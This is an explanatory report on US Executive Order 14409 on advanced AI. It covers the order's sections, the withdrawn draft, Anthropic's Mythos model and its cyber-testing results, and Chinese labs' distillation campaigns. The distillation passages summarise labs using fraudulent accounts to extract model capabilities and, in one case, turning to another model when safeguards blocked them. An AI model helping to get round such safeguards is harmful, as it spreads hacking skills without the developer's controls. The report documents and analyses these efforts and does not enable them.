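# Executive Order 14409 on Advanced AI and the Deregulatory Stance of the US Federal Government

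## What is Executive Order 14409, and what force does it have?

Executive Order 14409, "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security", is a set of instructions to US federal agencies that President Donald Trump signed on June 2, 2026. Most of the instructions concern cybersecurity. Agencies must protect their computer systems better, help hospitals and banks do the same, and set up a voluntary process through which AI companies can show the government their most capable models before release. The opening paragraph also states a principle, that the United States leads the world in AI partly because it refuses to stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation".

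The order's official text, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), takes up three pages of the June 5 Federal Register. Trump signed it without a ceremony, according to the San Mateo Daily Journal's *Trump signs an executive order that invites vetting of top AI models*, less than two weeks after he postponed the signing of a similar order (Fortune, 2026).

The order has five sections. Section 1 states its purpose and its policy of promoting AI and security together by working with private companies. Section 2 assigns six tasks in cyber defense. In section 3, Trump orders a secret test of AI models' cyber abilities and the voluntary framework for showing models to the government. Section 4 requires the attorney general to give priority to prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, under existing criminal laws such as those on computer fraud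 and wire fraud. Section 5 contains standard clauses that limit the legal effect of the other four.

### Terms

A frontier model is an AI model among the most capable in existence at the time, so which models qualify changes as the technology improves. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google build such models, and people in the industry call these companies "frontier labs". The narrower term "covered frontier model" means a model whose cyber capabilities pass a threshold that the government sets. Only cyber capabilities count, so a model could lead the world in chemistry and still not be covered. Trump left the threshold for officials to work out, and *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an explainer from Congress's research arm, the Congressional Research Service, lists the missing definition among the points lawmakers might want to examine.

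The order has no separate rules for releasing open-weight models. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so anyone can download and run it. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and sells access, and can therefore cut off a user or withdraw the model, whereas nobody can recall the copies of an open-weight model.

A software vulnerability is a flaw in a program that lets an outsider do something the owner never meant to allow, such as reading private files or taking over the machine. A patch is a small update that fixes the flaw. An AI model that is good at finding such flaws is useful to both attackers and defenders, and it matters a good deal who finds a flaw first.

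Critical infrastructure means the services a country can't easily do without, such as power, water, hospitals and banking. The order's examples are rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, which are all relatively small.

Executive Order 14409 uses the term "artificial intelligence" throughout because it predates a change in federal terminology. On September 29, 2026, Trump signed another order to replace that term in federal use, as the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the new term is "super intelligence" and that his science adviser got 60 days to draft a legal definition. That is why NIST's web page on AI, first published nine years earlier, is now titled *Super intelligence* (2017).

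### Who leads what

The order divides responsibility among several agencies. The Treasury, the Department of War (the administration's name for the Department of Defense since September 2025) and the Department of Homeland Security jointly lead the work on models in section 3. The Department of War acts through the NSA, and the Department of Homeland Security acts through CISA.

The National Security Agency (NSA) is an intelligence agency that spies on foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks. Its director sets the threshold for a covered frontier model after consulting several other officials. This is the most consequential technical judgment in the order, and it rests on a classified benchmark that outsiders cannot check.

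The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) defends civilian federal systems. Its main tool is the binding operational directive, which *Binding Operational Directive 16-02* (2016) describes as "a compulsory direction to federal, executive branch, departments and agencies". Congress authorized these directives in a 2014 statute. They do not apply to national security systems or to certain military and intelligence systems, so section 2 of the order sets separate tasks for those. They also do not bind private companies. When CISA issued a directive on cloud security, it could only urge everyone outside the civilian agencies to follow the same guidance.

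The Treasury Department leads the clearinghouse, which coordinates the search for software vulnerabilities and the distribution of patches. The Treasury may seem an odd choice for this work, and the order doesn't explain it. Part of the job is to "deconflict" scanning, which means keeping several organizations from unknowingly probing the same software.

The order gives the Commerce Department a smaller role than its record with AI companies might suggest. The three lead departments must consult it through the director of NIST, its standards institute. Commerce also houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute, which tests models by agreement with their developers. The order does not name CAISI. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months* that CAISI's director, Chris Fall, resigned in July 2026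 after three months, leaving it without a permanent head.

The National Cyber Director, a White House official who coordinates cybersecurity policy, has a say in most of the tasks in sections 2 and 3 but leads none of them. Since October 2026 there has also been a "Super Intelligence Force" under the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton. Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also belong to it, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026).

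### The timetable

Trump gave the agencies either 30 or 60 days from the date of signing, which works out to July 2 or August 1, 2026.

| Task | Lead | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Prioritize the cyber defense of national security systems | Committee on National Security Systems | July 2 |
| Prioritize the cyber defense of the military's systems | Secretary of War | July 2 |
| Issue binding directives for civilian agencies; widen access to cyber tools | Homeland Security, through CISA | July 2 |
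| Form the clearinghouse | Treasury | July 2 |
| Check whether existing grant programs can fund AI vulnerability detection | Office of Management and Budget | July 2 |
| Expand the hiring of cybersecurity specialists | Office of Personnel Management | August 1 |
| Develop the classified benchmark and set the threshold | Treasury, NSA and CISA; the NSA's director decides the threshold | August 1 |
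| Design the voluntary framework | Treasury, NSA and CISA | August 1 |

The attorney general's task in section 4 has no deadline.

### What an executive order can and cannot do

The US Constitution does not mention executive orders, and no statute gives the president a general power to issue them. Presidents have nevertheless issued them since George Washington, and the practice is widely accepted. The usual description, which the Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders* quotes from a 1957 House committee report, is that they are directives or actions by the president and may have the force of law when they rest on authority from the Constitution or a statute.

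The president is the superior of the Treasury Secretary and the director of CISA, and can tell them how to use the powers they already have. Private companies don't answer to him, so he can impose a duty on them only if a law lets him. Congress has passed some laws that do. *Executive Orders* (Richards, 2021) gives the example of the Defense Production Act, which lets a president allocate scarce materials and require companies to put defense contracts first. Trump invoked it in April 2020 to keep meat and poultry plants running during the pandemic.

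The classic case of a president acting without such a law is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. During the Korean War, President Harry Truman ordered his Secretary of Commerce to take over most of the country's steel mills because a strike threatened production. The steel companies sued, and the Supreme Court ruled against Truman. No statute authorized the seizure, and in 1947 Congress had considered and rejected seizure as a way to settle labor disputes. Courts still use the framework from Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion in the case. Under it, a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorized the act, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when the act goes against the will of Congress.

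Executive Order 14409 opens by invoking "the Constitution and the laws of the United States" but cites no particular statute that would let the president give orders to AI developers. This wording is common and is not a defect in an order addressed to agencies. But the lack of a specific statute would matter if an official tried to make a company hand over a model using the order alone. Unless the government could identify an act of Congress that authorized the demand, it would be acting in Jackson's uncertain zone at best.

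An executive order can't provide new money either, since only Congress can appropriate it. In his first term, Trump tried to withhold federal grants from cities that limited their cooperation with immigration enforcement. A federal appeals court held in 2018 that the power to spend belongs to Congress, and that Congress had not authorized him to add such a condition. Trump avoids that problem in the new order by not seeking new money. Section 2 only directs the budget office to find out whether existing grant programs have relevant funds available. The Congressional Research Service points out that it is therefore unclear who will pay for the clearinghouse, for which the Treasury made no specific request in its 2027 budget.

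An executive order stays in force after the president who signed it leaves office, but a successor can revoke it with another order, without anyone else's agreement. Richards traces one example through four presidencies. In 1992 George H. W. Bush required most federal contractors to post a notice that workers need not join a union. Bill Clinton revoked the requirement in 1993, George W. Bush restored it in 2001, and Barack Obama revoked it again in 2009. A president has already revoked a predecessor's AI order once, when Trump rescinded President Joe Biden's order of October 2023 on his first day back in office. Congress can also write an order into statute, which makes it much harder to remove, or pass a law to override it, though the National Constitution Center notes that an override is possible only where the president acted on power that Congress had delegated.

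### The limits in section 5

The order's closing clauses, which are similar to those in many executive orders, state nearly all the limits just described. Agencies must carry out the order "consistent with applicable law and subject to the availability of appropriations", so it cannot change a statute or release money that Congress has not provided.

Another clause preserves the authority that the law already grants to an agency or its head. The order therefore neither adds to nor reduces any agency's legal power. The Commerce Department, for example, keeps its control over exports.

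Under section 5(c), the clause that matters most to outsiders, the order creates no right or benefit that anyone can enforce against the United States in court. A rural hospital that never receives the promised security tools can't sue for them on the basis of the order, and a developer that objects to the NSA's threshold can't rely on the order to contest it. Outsiders can't use the order to enforce its deadlines either, so if an agency missed July 2, it was up to the president to object. People can still go to court to challenge what an agency does under an executive order if it conflicts with a statute or the Constitution.

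### Voluntary agreement, reporting and licensing

People often disagree about whether the order amounts to regulation, partly because they use that word for quite different arrangements. Asking what happens when a company refuses to cooperate helps clarify the disagreement.

A company that does not comply with a voluntary agreement faces no legal consequences. Before the order, NIST had voluntary agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to each company's major new models before and after public release. The Congressional Research Service identifies two weaknesses, both typical of voluntary agreements: the agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests, and not every frontier company had signed one.

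A duty to report legally requires a company to give the government certain information, such as what it is training or the results of its safety tests. The company may still release the product when it likes. Biden's 2023 order imposed testing and reporting requirements on AI developers, according to the law firm Linklaters' summary of the new order.

Licensing goes furthest because a company may not release its product until the government gives permission, as with new medicines in the US. A slow official can block a product as effectively as a hostile one, which is a large part of why AI developers fear licensing.

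A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal is harder to classify. It would have the Energy Department conduct mandatory reviews of advanced AI systems, and Hawley told Roll Call (2026) on the day Trump signed his order that Congress should enact it. A mandatory review goes further than a reporting requirement, and it becomes licensing if the developer must wait for a favorable result before release.

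On paper, Executive Order 14409 sets up a voluntary arrangement. Developers "would be able to" show their models to the government, and the order contains no penalty for those that don't. Section 3(c) adds that nothing in that section authorizes a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new AI models. The White House's summary, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, omits the words "in this section", which makes the assurance sound broader than it is. Section 3(c) stops officials from treating section 3 as a source of licensing power, but it does not forbid licensing under another law, and Congress could still create a license. Companies may also feel pressure to take part despite the order's wording. In October 2026, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner 2026) referred to a "de facto" licensing system.

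## Why was the order written, and why was its first version withdrawn?

The White House had been working on AI policy for some time, but this order became urgent because of one model, Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on April 7, 2026. Trump planned to sign a text almost identical to the final order on May 21, but called off the ceremony a few hours beforehand. Fear that a voluntary process would turn into licensing contributed to the twelve-day delay.

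### Mythos and Project Glasswing

Mythos is a general-purpose language model that is unusually good at finding security flaws in software, though Anthropic did not train it specifically for that. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) attributes the skill to general improvements in coding and reasoning. The researchers put a program and its source code on an isolated system, asked the model to find a security vulnerability, and let it read the code, run the program and test its guesses. Many copies worked at once, each on a different file. This produced thousands of flaws that the model rated as high or critical in severity. Human contractors checked 198 of the reports and agreed exactly with the model's rating in 89% of cases.

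The oldest flaw had existed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and would have let an attacker crash machines remotely. It depended on two errors that were normally harmless on their own, which may be why nobody had noticed it. The whole search of OpenBSD took a thousand runs and cost less than $20,000.

To use a flaw, an attacker also needs an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of it. Anthropic's previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, had turned a set of Firefox flaws into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. When Carlini and colleagues repeated the experiment with Mythos, they got 181 working exploits. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked the model for an exploit in the evening and had a working one the next morning.

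Anthropic sells the model, and critics accused the company of overhyping it, according to The Star's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026). Outsiders could check little at first. More than 99% of the flaws were still unpatched, so Anthropic withheld the details and published cryptographic fingerprints that would let it prove later what it had found.

The British government's testers had access to the model itself, so their results are better evidence. In the UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Mythos succeeded 73% of the time at expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first model to finish a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The institute estimates that the attack would take a human about 20 hours.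 But the simulated network had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. The institute therefore concluded only that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had access to the network. In May, a newer version succeeded in six of ten attempts and also completed a second simulation that the first version had failed, according to Shah (2026) in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*.

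Anthropic decided against a general release of Mythos. Instead, it gave access to eleven partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software, under a plan announced in *Project Glasswing* (2026). They were to find and patch flaws before models with similar abilities became common. But a small group from a private online forum gained access on the day of the announcement, according to documents and an unnamed person cited by Lowenkron and Anderson in *Anthropic plan to expand Mythos access opposed by White House*.

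When the news reached Washington, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called Wall Street's chief executives to an urgent meeting about Mythos, according to *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (O'Brien, 2026). The administration was in a legal fight with Anthropic at the time. The company had refused to let the military use its models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. In response, Pentagon chief Pete Hegseth had labeled it a supply chain risk, and Trump had told agencies to stop using its products. By late April the White House was drafting guidance that would let agencies use Anthropic's models again, including Mythos, according to unnamed sources in Axios' *White House workshops plan to bring back Anthropic* (2026). Several people told Defense One (2026) that the NSA was already testing Mythos.

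Anthropic then proposed giving Mythos to about 70 more organizations, for a total of around 120, and the White House objected. An unnamed official confirmed the objection to Lowenkron and Anderson. The Wall Street Journal's sources said the White House was concerned about security and worried that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve more users without hampering the government's own use. An Anthropic spokesperson disputed the second reason in Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026), saying "Compute is not a constraint" and adding that talks about bringing in more users continued.

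Lowenkron and Anderson described an objection rather than a formal order, but it seems to have delayed the expansion. Kahn (2026), in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*, called the result a kind of ad hoc licensing for one model. The government did not scrutinize the expansion of OpenAI's access program in the same way, although OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was almost as capable in tests by the company and the UK institute. Anthropic eventually added 150 organizations in 15 countries on June 2, the day Trump signed the order, according to Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026).

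### Who should test, and how strictly

Government officials disagreed about which agency should examine such models. The Commerce Department already had CAISI, which signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in early May. The Office of the National Cyber Director instead wanted a large evaluation center under the Director of National Intelligence, according to The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself*. Commerce officials resisted. *In turf battle over AI, U.S. spy agencies vie for more sway* quotes an unnamed person who called the struggle a "knife fight".

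The intelligence agencies had a practical case because, as Kahn notes, CAISI's experts do not necessarily have access to classified information or the advanced cyber expertise found in parts of the national security establishment. Early access would also let the spy agencies study and exploit the tools before Russia and China learned of the new capabilities, an unnamed official told Politico in a story that appears in Simple News Channel's *White House distances itself from tighter AI regulation* (2026).

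Moving the work to the intelligence agencies makes it more secret. Görgen (2026), in *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal*, contrasts these agencies, which classify their evaluations by default, with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which has to consult the public on its rules and defend its decisions in court.

The FDA comparison came from Kevin Hassett, the director of the White House National Economic Council. On May 6 he told Fox Business that the White House was studying an order under which future AI models that create vulnerabilities would be released to the public once "proven safe, just like an FDA drug". Requiring that proof before release would be licensing, whether or not Hassett meant it that way. He also said it was "really quite likely" that testing would extend to all AI companies, according to Claims Journal's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett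 Says* (2026).

White House Chief of Staff Susie Wiles replied on X that night that the president and his administration "are not in the business of picking winners and losers" (Bloomberg, *Top Trump Aide Says Administration Won't Pick Winners in AI Race*, 2026). She added that innovators, "not bureaucracy", would drive safe deployment. The next day an unnamed senior official told Politico that Hassett's words were somewhat out of context and that the White House wanted partnership with companies.

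Hassett's remark had some basis, though. Unnamed sources in The Daily Signal's *Trump AI Executive Order Will Likely Punt on Security Concerns* (2026) described an earlier draft that would have required companies to give officials early access. Some officials had also wanted to make review a condition of government contracts. Industry disliked any version in which an official could withhold approval. Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta help fund, told Politico that a company could lose weeks or months of sales while an approved competitor went ahead.

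The compulsory version appears to have been dropped by May 8. Bloomberg's *US Prepares AI Security Order That Omits Mandatory Model Tests* (2026) reported, citing people familiar with the draft, that it stopped short of requiring government approval. The version Trump refused to sign two weeks later was the voluntary one.

### The draft and the canceled signing

Politico obtained the unsigned draft and published it on May 22 in *Read Trump's unsigned AI executive order* (Cai, 2026). The full text also appears in Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet*. The draft had the same title and the same five sections as the later order. Under it, developers could choose to give the government access to covered frontier models for up to 90 days before releasing them to trusted partners. Many news reports described this as 90 days before public release, but the public might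 have waited longer.

Pigman (2026) reports in *Who killed Trump's AI order?* that tech companies had pushed for 14 days. Ninety days is a long time in this industry. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) support the draft in *AI Governance by Phone Call*, but they note that companies recently released six models in three months, and they doubt that CAISI could have reviewed them all.

The White House had invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to the signing, and some executives were already flying to Washington when Trump told reporters that he had postponed it. He said, "We're leading China, we're leading everybody", and that he did not want to get in the way of that lead (Binkley, 2026, *Trump says he's postponing signing an executive order on AI*). He also said the order "could have been a blocker" (Nextgov/FCW, 2026, *White House postpones signing of AI executive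 order*).

That is Trump's on-the-record explanation, and he did not say which parts of the text he disliked. Other explanations come mostly from anonymous sources. Some told Nextgov/FCW that several chief executives couldn't attend. A source quoted by Frazier and Rozenshtein said that Trump "just hates regulation". Most accounts, however, focus on a call from David Sacks.

Sacks is a venture capitalist who served as Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency until late March. According to the Washington Post report reprinted as *Silicon override* (2026), officials briefed him on the draft that week, and he told them he could accept it but wanted a shorter window. He then raised objections directly with Trump, which surprised those officials. Accounts differ on whether he first did so on Wednesday night or Thursday morning.

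The Post also reported, citing three unnamed people, that Elon Musk and Meta's chief executive Mark Zuckerberg, who both run companies that develop advanced AI, had warned Trump about the order. Musk replied publicly that the report was false, that he still did not know what was in the order, and that Trump had spoken to him only after declining to sign. Meta gave the same timing for Zuckerberg's call. The Post's chronology partly supports them, since it places both calls on Thursday afternoon, after Trump had spoken to reporters that morning. The calls are therefore very unlikely to have caused the postponement, but they may have made Trump more resolved not to sign. One person said that Trump told his staff after the calls that the order could not move forward.

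Semafor's unnamed sources described a broader campaign in which the industry found sympathetic officials in the vice president's office and at the National Economic Council. Hassett, the council's director, had compared AI models with drugs two weeks earlier.

### Sacks's two arguments

Sacks argued that voluntary vetting would become licensing in practice, because companies would end up waiting for the government's approval, which would slow their releases. He also argued that a later administration could easily make the process mandatory. Both arguments come from unnamed officials' accounts of what he said in private.

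He made similar arguments in public that month. Pigman reports that on his podcast he accepted that the concerns about Mythos were legitimate, but said that government approvals would be "solving a problem that didn't really exist" because companies were already keeping such models from the public. He accused "AI ideologues or doomers" of using Mythos to build a permanent bureaucracy. He also told Fox Business that Chinese models would have advanced cyber capabilities within six months. Görgen reads this as an argument for strengthening American computer systems rather than constraining American companies.

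The drafters' answer to the second argument was that the order would not bind future administrations anyway. This is true but less reassuring than it sounds, because a successor could drop the clause against licensing as easily as the rest. A new president would also inherit a working test, a threshold and staff who knew how to use them. The order would have made a mandate easier to run, though a mandate would still have needed authority from Congress to be lawful.

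The first argument concerns how officials and companies behave, so no drafting could fully answer it. The dispute over Mythos in April gave it some support, since the White House had apparently held up a company's plans without any licensing law. But the White House had also done so without an executive order. Frazier and Rozenshtein make this point against Sacks, arguing that without an order the government still gets involved, but case by case and with no stable rules. Another case came on June 12, when a private letter from the Commerce Department restricted foreign access to a newer Anthropic model, as Schneider (2026) reported in *Emergency Pod*.

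### Who wanted the order

Not all AI companies sided with Sacks. Anthropic and OpenAI, whose models had caused most of the alarm, had indicated that they favored the voluntary system, according to Kahn. After the signing, both companies and Google publicly called the order an important step.

Görgen counts Wiles, Bessent and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross among those who saw Mythos as a national security emergency. Wiles opposed "bureaucracy", but evidently not a voluntary review. Frazier and Rozenshtein suggest that Bessent's influence may also explain why the Treasury leads the clearinghouse. An unnamed source in Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) said that companies and infrastructure operators trusted Bessent as "a sober actor".

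Some of Trump's most loyal supporters wanted him to go further than the draft order. Days before the planned signing, his former adviser Steve Bannon and more than 60 others urged him, in an open letter organized by the conservative group Humans First, to have the government test and approve powerful models before release. The draft stated that it did not authorize such a requirement.

Polls also found support for government oversight of AI models. On May 22, the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that campaigns on the risk that AI could threaten humanity's existence, published a survey of Republican voters. In it, 79% favored government safety testing before release, and 87% favored a government power to block models that threaten national security. The institute has a stake in the result, and asking about a "national security threat" makes agreement more likely. Still, a YouGov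 poll with the Institute for Family Studies, cited by The Daily Signal, found that 82% of American voters supported requiring early access for officials. Neither poll shows how much voters care about the issue compared with, say, prices.

### What changed in the signed text

Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, called the signed order "nearly identical" to the leaked draft, and a comparison with the Federal Register text supports this. Apart from the cut from 90 days to 30, the only substantive change is that the agencies designing the benchmark and the voluntary framework must consult the Secretary of Commerce, through the director of NIST, whereas the draft required them to consult the director.

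The signed order adds the secretary of commerce, whom the draft did not mention. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) presents the reference to NIST as the new part, but the draft already named NIST's director. The change gives the secretary a formal place in the discussion, a small consolation after the fight over testing, while the NSA's director still decides which models are covered. The remaining differences are editorial, such as "Federal Government" in place of "U.S. Government". The clause against licensing appeared word for word in the draft.

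Politico called the shorter window a victory for the AI industry. Sean Cooksey, a former counsel to Vice President JD Vance who now works for the lobbying firm BGR, considered it a minor one. He wrote in BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) that Sacks may have won the battle over delay but "lost the war". The order's text better supports Cooksey's view. A shorter review reduces the delay that worried Trump, but the new wording does not make the process less likely to become licensing in practice, or harder for a later president to make mandatory. Trump signed the draft Sacks had said he could accept, with the shorter window Sacks had asked for at the time.

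## How does the order treat AI as an economic and security asset?

Section 1 gives the reasons for the rest of the order and assigns no tasks. It is the only section that explains AI's value to the country. Its central claim is that advanced AI capabilities "make our Nation stronger, but also introduce new national security considerations". The policy statement that follows has three aims: to modernize government and private computer systems and harden them against attack, to protect American intellectual property from adversaries, and to cultivate the country's advanced AI-enabled capabilities.

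According to the Congressional Research Service's summary, the order frames AI as both a strategic asset and an "emerging attack vector", or a new way for attackers to get in. The same model is often both, as Mythos is, so the government can't easily ban the threat and keep the asset, but it can influence who gets the capability first. Section 1 emphasizes speed and treats rapid deployment as a form of defense. In it, the administration promises to work with industry so that "the best and most secure technology is deployed rapidly" against threats.

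The rest of the order treats the three aims very unequally. Hardening takes up most of section 2. "Cultivating capabilities" could cover almost anything, but the tasks closest to it (AI tools for defenders, possible grants for detecting vulnerabilities, more hiring) also concern cybersecurity. No task promotes AI exports, investment or general research, and the economic half of section 1 amounts to a promise to leave developers alone. Steven Tiell, one of ten Atlantic Council experts who respond to the order in *Reading between the lines of Trump’s new executive order on AI* (deBlanc-Knowles, Bansal and colleagues, 2026), calls its framing "almost entirely security-focused", which is a fair description of the tasks.

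### The race argument

The order's argument linking AI's economic and security value depends on competition with China, although the order never mentions China. The administration states the premise on its AI website, *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan*, which describes the United States as being in a race for global dominance in which "whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set the global standards" and gain the economic and security benefits.

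In the order's reasoning, leading AI companies bring growth and give the armed forces and intelligence agencies better tools than rivals have. A rule that slows American developers narrows their lead because it does not slow Chinese ones. By this logic, slowing developers weakens the country's security as well as its economy, and a safety rule is justified only if it prevents more harm than the lost lead would cause. This argument links the order's opening attack on regulation to its subject, cyber defense.

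Kit Conklin, another of the Atlantic Council's experts, accepts this reasoning. He compares the order to the Federal Reserve's "dual mandate" to pursue both stable prices and high employment. He thinks a voluntary framework lets the government deal with dangerous models "without ceding the innovation race to Beijing". But when the Fed's two goals conflict, it has to decide which matters more, and Section 1 of the order provides no way to make that decision.

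Matthew Ferren of the Council on Foreign Relations doubts that the administration has a consistent view of how to compete with China. In *Assessing Trump's Executive Order on AI Oversight* (Ferren and Nguyen), he describes three possible approaches: free American companies from regulation while hindering China's efforts to catch up, take control of AI for military advantage, or act now against the worst risks. The order opens with the first approach but mostly carries out the third. A memorandum that Trump signed three days later leans toward the second.

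The size of the American lead depends on what is measured. Raul Brens Jr. of the Atlantic Council warns that adversaries are generally closer than Americans like to admit. In cyber capabilities, which matter most to the order, the gap was real in the summer of 2026. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reports that British and American government testers found Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, significantly weaker than other frontier models. But the gap may not last. Ferren points out that researchers have already reproduced Mythos-style reasoning about vulnerabilities with open-weight systems.

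The premise that regulation would erode the US lead is harder to support, because China regulates AI models more heavily than the United States does. Matt Petit, also writing in deBlanc-Knowles and colleagues, reports that China's internet regulator requires safety evaluations and political alignment before release, and that the government then pushes approved models quickly and cheaply into industry. Petit is less reliable on the American side, since he quotes section 3(c) as a ban on code audits, but the section does not mention audits. If he is right about China, mandatory review is compatible with fast adoption. It may still slow the invention of better models, which would be consistent with China's position behind the United States. None of the experts at either think tank measures how much a particular rule would reduce the lead.

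Nitansha Bansal, a colleague of Petit's, thinks the administration has already begun to abandon the premise and "seems to acknowledge" that only regulation can reduce some AI risks. Her reading overstates the order, which requires no review, although it does treat some models as dangerous enough for officials to see them early.

### How a rival can take a model

Intellectual property matters to the race argument because a rival that can copy a model does not have to invent it. One way to copy a model is to steal its weights, the files a thief would need to run it without the developer's permission or controls. *Securing the Backbone of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that a cyberattack on an AI data center could expose a model's weights and make the model cheaper to replicate. American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) describes insiders who could use their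 physical access to steal intellectual property or sabotage equipment. It also cites a survey in which 61% of professionals named physical security as a leading threat to US data centers, up from 40% in 2024.

The other method is distillation, in which a developer sends a stronger model many questions, saves the answers, and trains its own model to imitate them. This requires no break-in, and although the developer does not obtain the original weights, it can gain similar abilities with much less time and money. Companies routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. The dispute is about competitors who do it secretly, through false accounts and against the terms of service. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, Trump's science and technology adviser, said that legitimate distillation plays "a vital role" in open innovation but that covert, industrial-scale distillation is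 unacceptable.

In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reported that the Chinese labs DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) named seven Chinese labs, including those three, and attributed over 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone.

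The case closest to the order's concerns involves Zhipu, known outside China as Z.ai. According to Anthropic, Zhipu tried to copy the cyber capabilities of Anthropic's Fable model, gave up because of Fable's safeguards, and turned to another American company's leading model. Because the original developer's safeguards do not carry over to a distilled copy, a lab that distills a model's hacking skills both takes an economic asset and spreads a security threat.

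Anthropic is the injured party, competes with these labs, and has consistently supported export controls, so it has reasons to stress the danger. An article from Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai attributes the American response to deeper unease about China's AI advances. The counts also measure how hard the labs tried, not how much they gained. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026), which favors sanctions, conceded in the spring that the public record did not yet show how much any particular lab depended on distillation.

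Better evidence arrived in the fall. In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that new methods had cut the data distillers harvested by around 90 to 99 percent. In November, Z.ai was behind schedule with its next flagship model, partly because of better safeguards against distillation, according to an unnamed person in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost access to overseas computing power. A Commerce Department rule that took effect on November 19 restricts that access through licensing. The accounts about Z.ai and Moonshot are anonymous, and a company that is behind schedule may prefer to blame the US government. Z.ai also released a smaller model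 that week, which it says matches much larger ones.

Still, the delays complicate the race argument. Private security measures slowed at least one Chinese lab, and a licensing rule threatened to slow two. This suggests that the American lead depends on more than freedom from regulation, though it doesn't prove that regulating American developers would be harmless, because a rule aimed at Chinese buyers differs from one aimed at OpenAI. Anthropic also reported seeing no distillation attempts against Mythos, which the public cannot use. Competitors can only distill a model whose answers they can get, so holding a model back may sometimes protect the lead better than releasing it quickly.

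### An aim with no task

No section of the order tells an agency to protect American models from theft, and the White House's list of what the order does doesn't mention such protection. Intellectual property comes up again only in section 3(b), which calls for safeguards when developers show their models to the government. Those safeguards protect companies from government leaks, not from foreign labs. Section 4 is slightly more relevant because it prioritizes prosecuting AI-assisted break-ins, which could include one at an AI developer. It would not cover a break-in carried out without AI, and it is doubtful whether it would cover a lab that used false accounts to ask Claude questions.

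Some of the missing work had already begun. PBS's *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies 'exploiting' AI models* (2026) reported that on April 23, Kratsios signed a memo accusing entities "principally based in China" of deliberate distillation campaigns. He promised to share information with American companies and to explore ways to hold foreign actors accountable. A day earlier, a House committee had advanced a bill that would publicly list the labs responsible and authorize sanctions against them. Just Security observed that neither step yet imposed any consequences.

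The administration could have imposed some through the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organizations that American companies need a license to supply. A government panel approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing, according to Stan (2026), in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*. Bessent said in July that sanctions and listings for distillation would be "on the table". By mid-October the government had not listed any organization for distillation, according to Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action*. The administration evidently also values good relations with China, which the race argument leaves out.

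AI companies hesitate to share details of distillation attacks because they are unsure what antitrust law lets competitors tell each other. Just Security recommends that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission issue guidance confirming that narrow exchanges of this kind are lawful. Such guidance would have suited the order's deregulatory stance, because it would help companies protect their models without adding a new rule.

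### National Security Presidential Memorandum 11

On June 5, three days after the order, Trump signed a memorandum that supplies some of what the order leaves out. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) is addressed to the "national security enterprise", its term for the Department of War, the intelligence agencies and other agencies with a national security role. It replaces NSM-25, a Biden administration memorandum.

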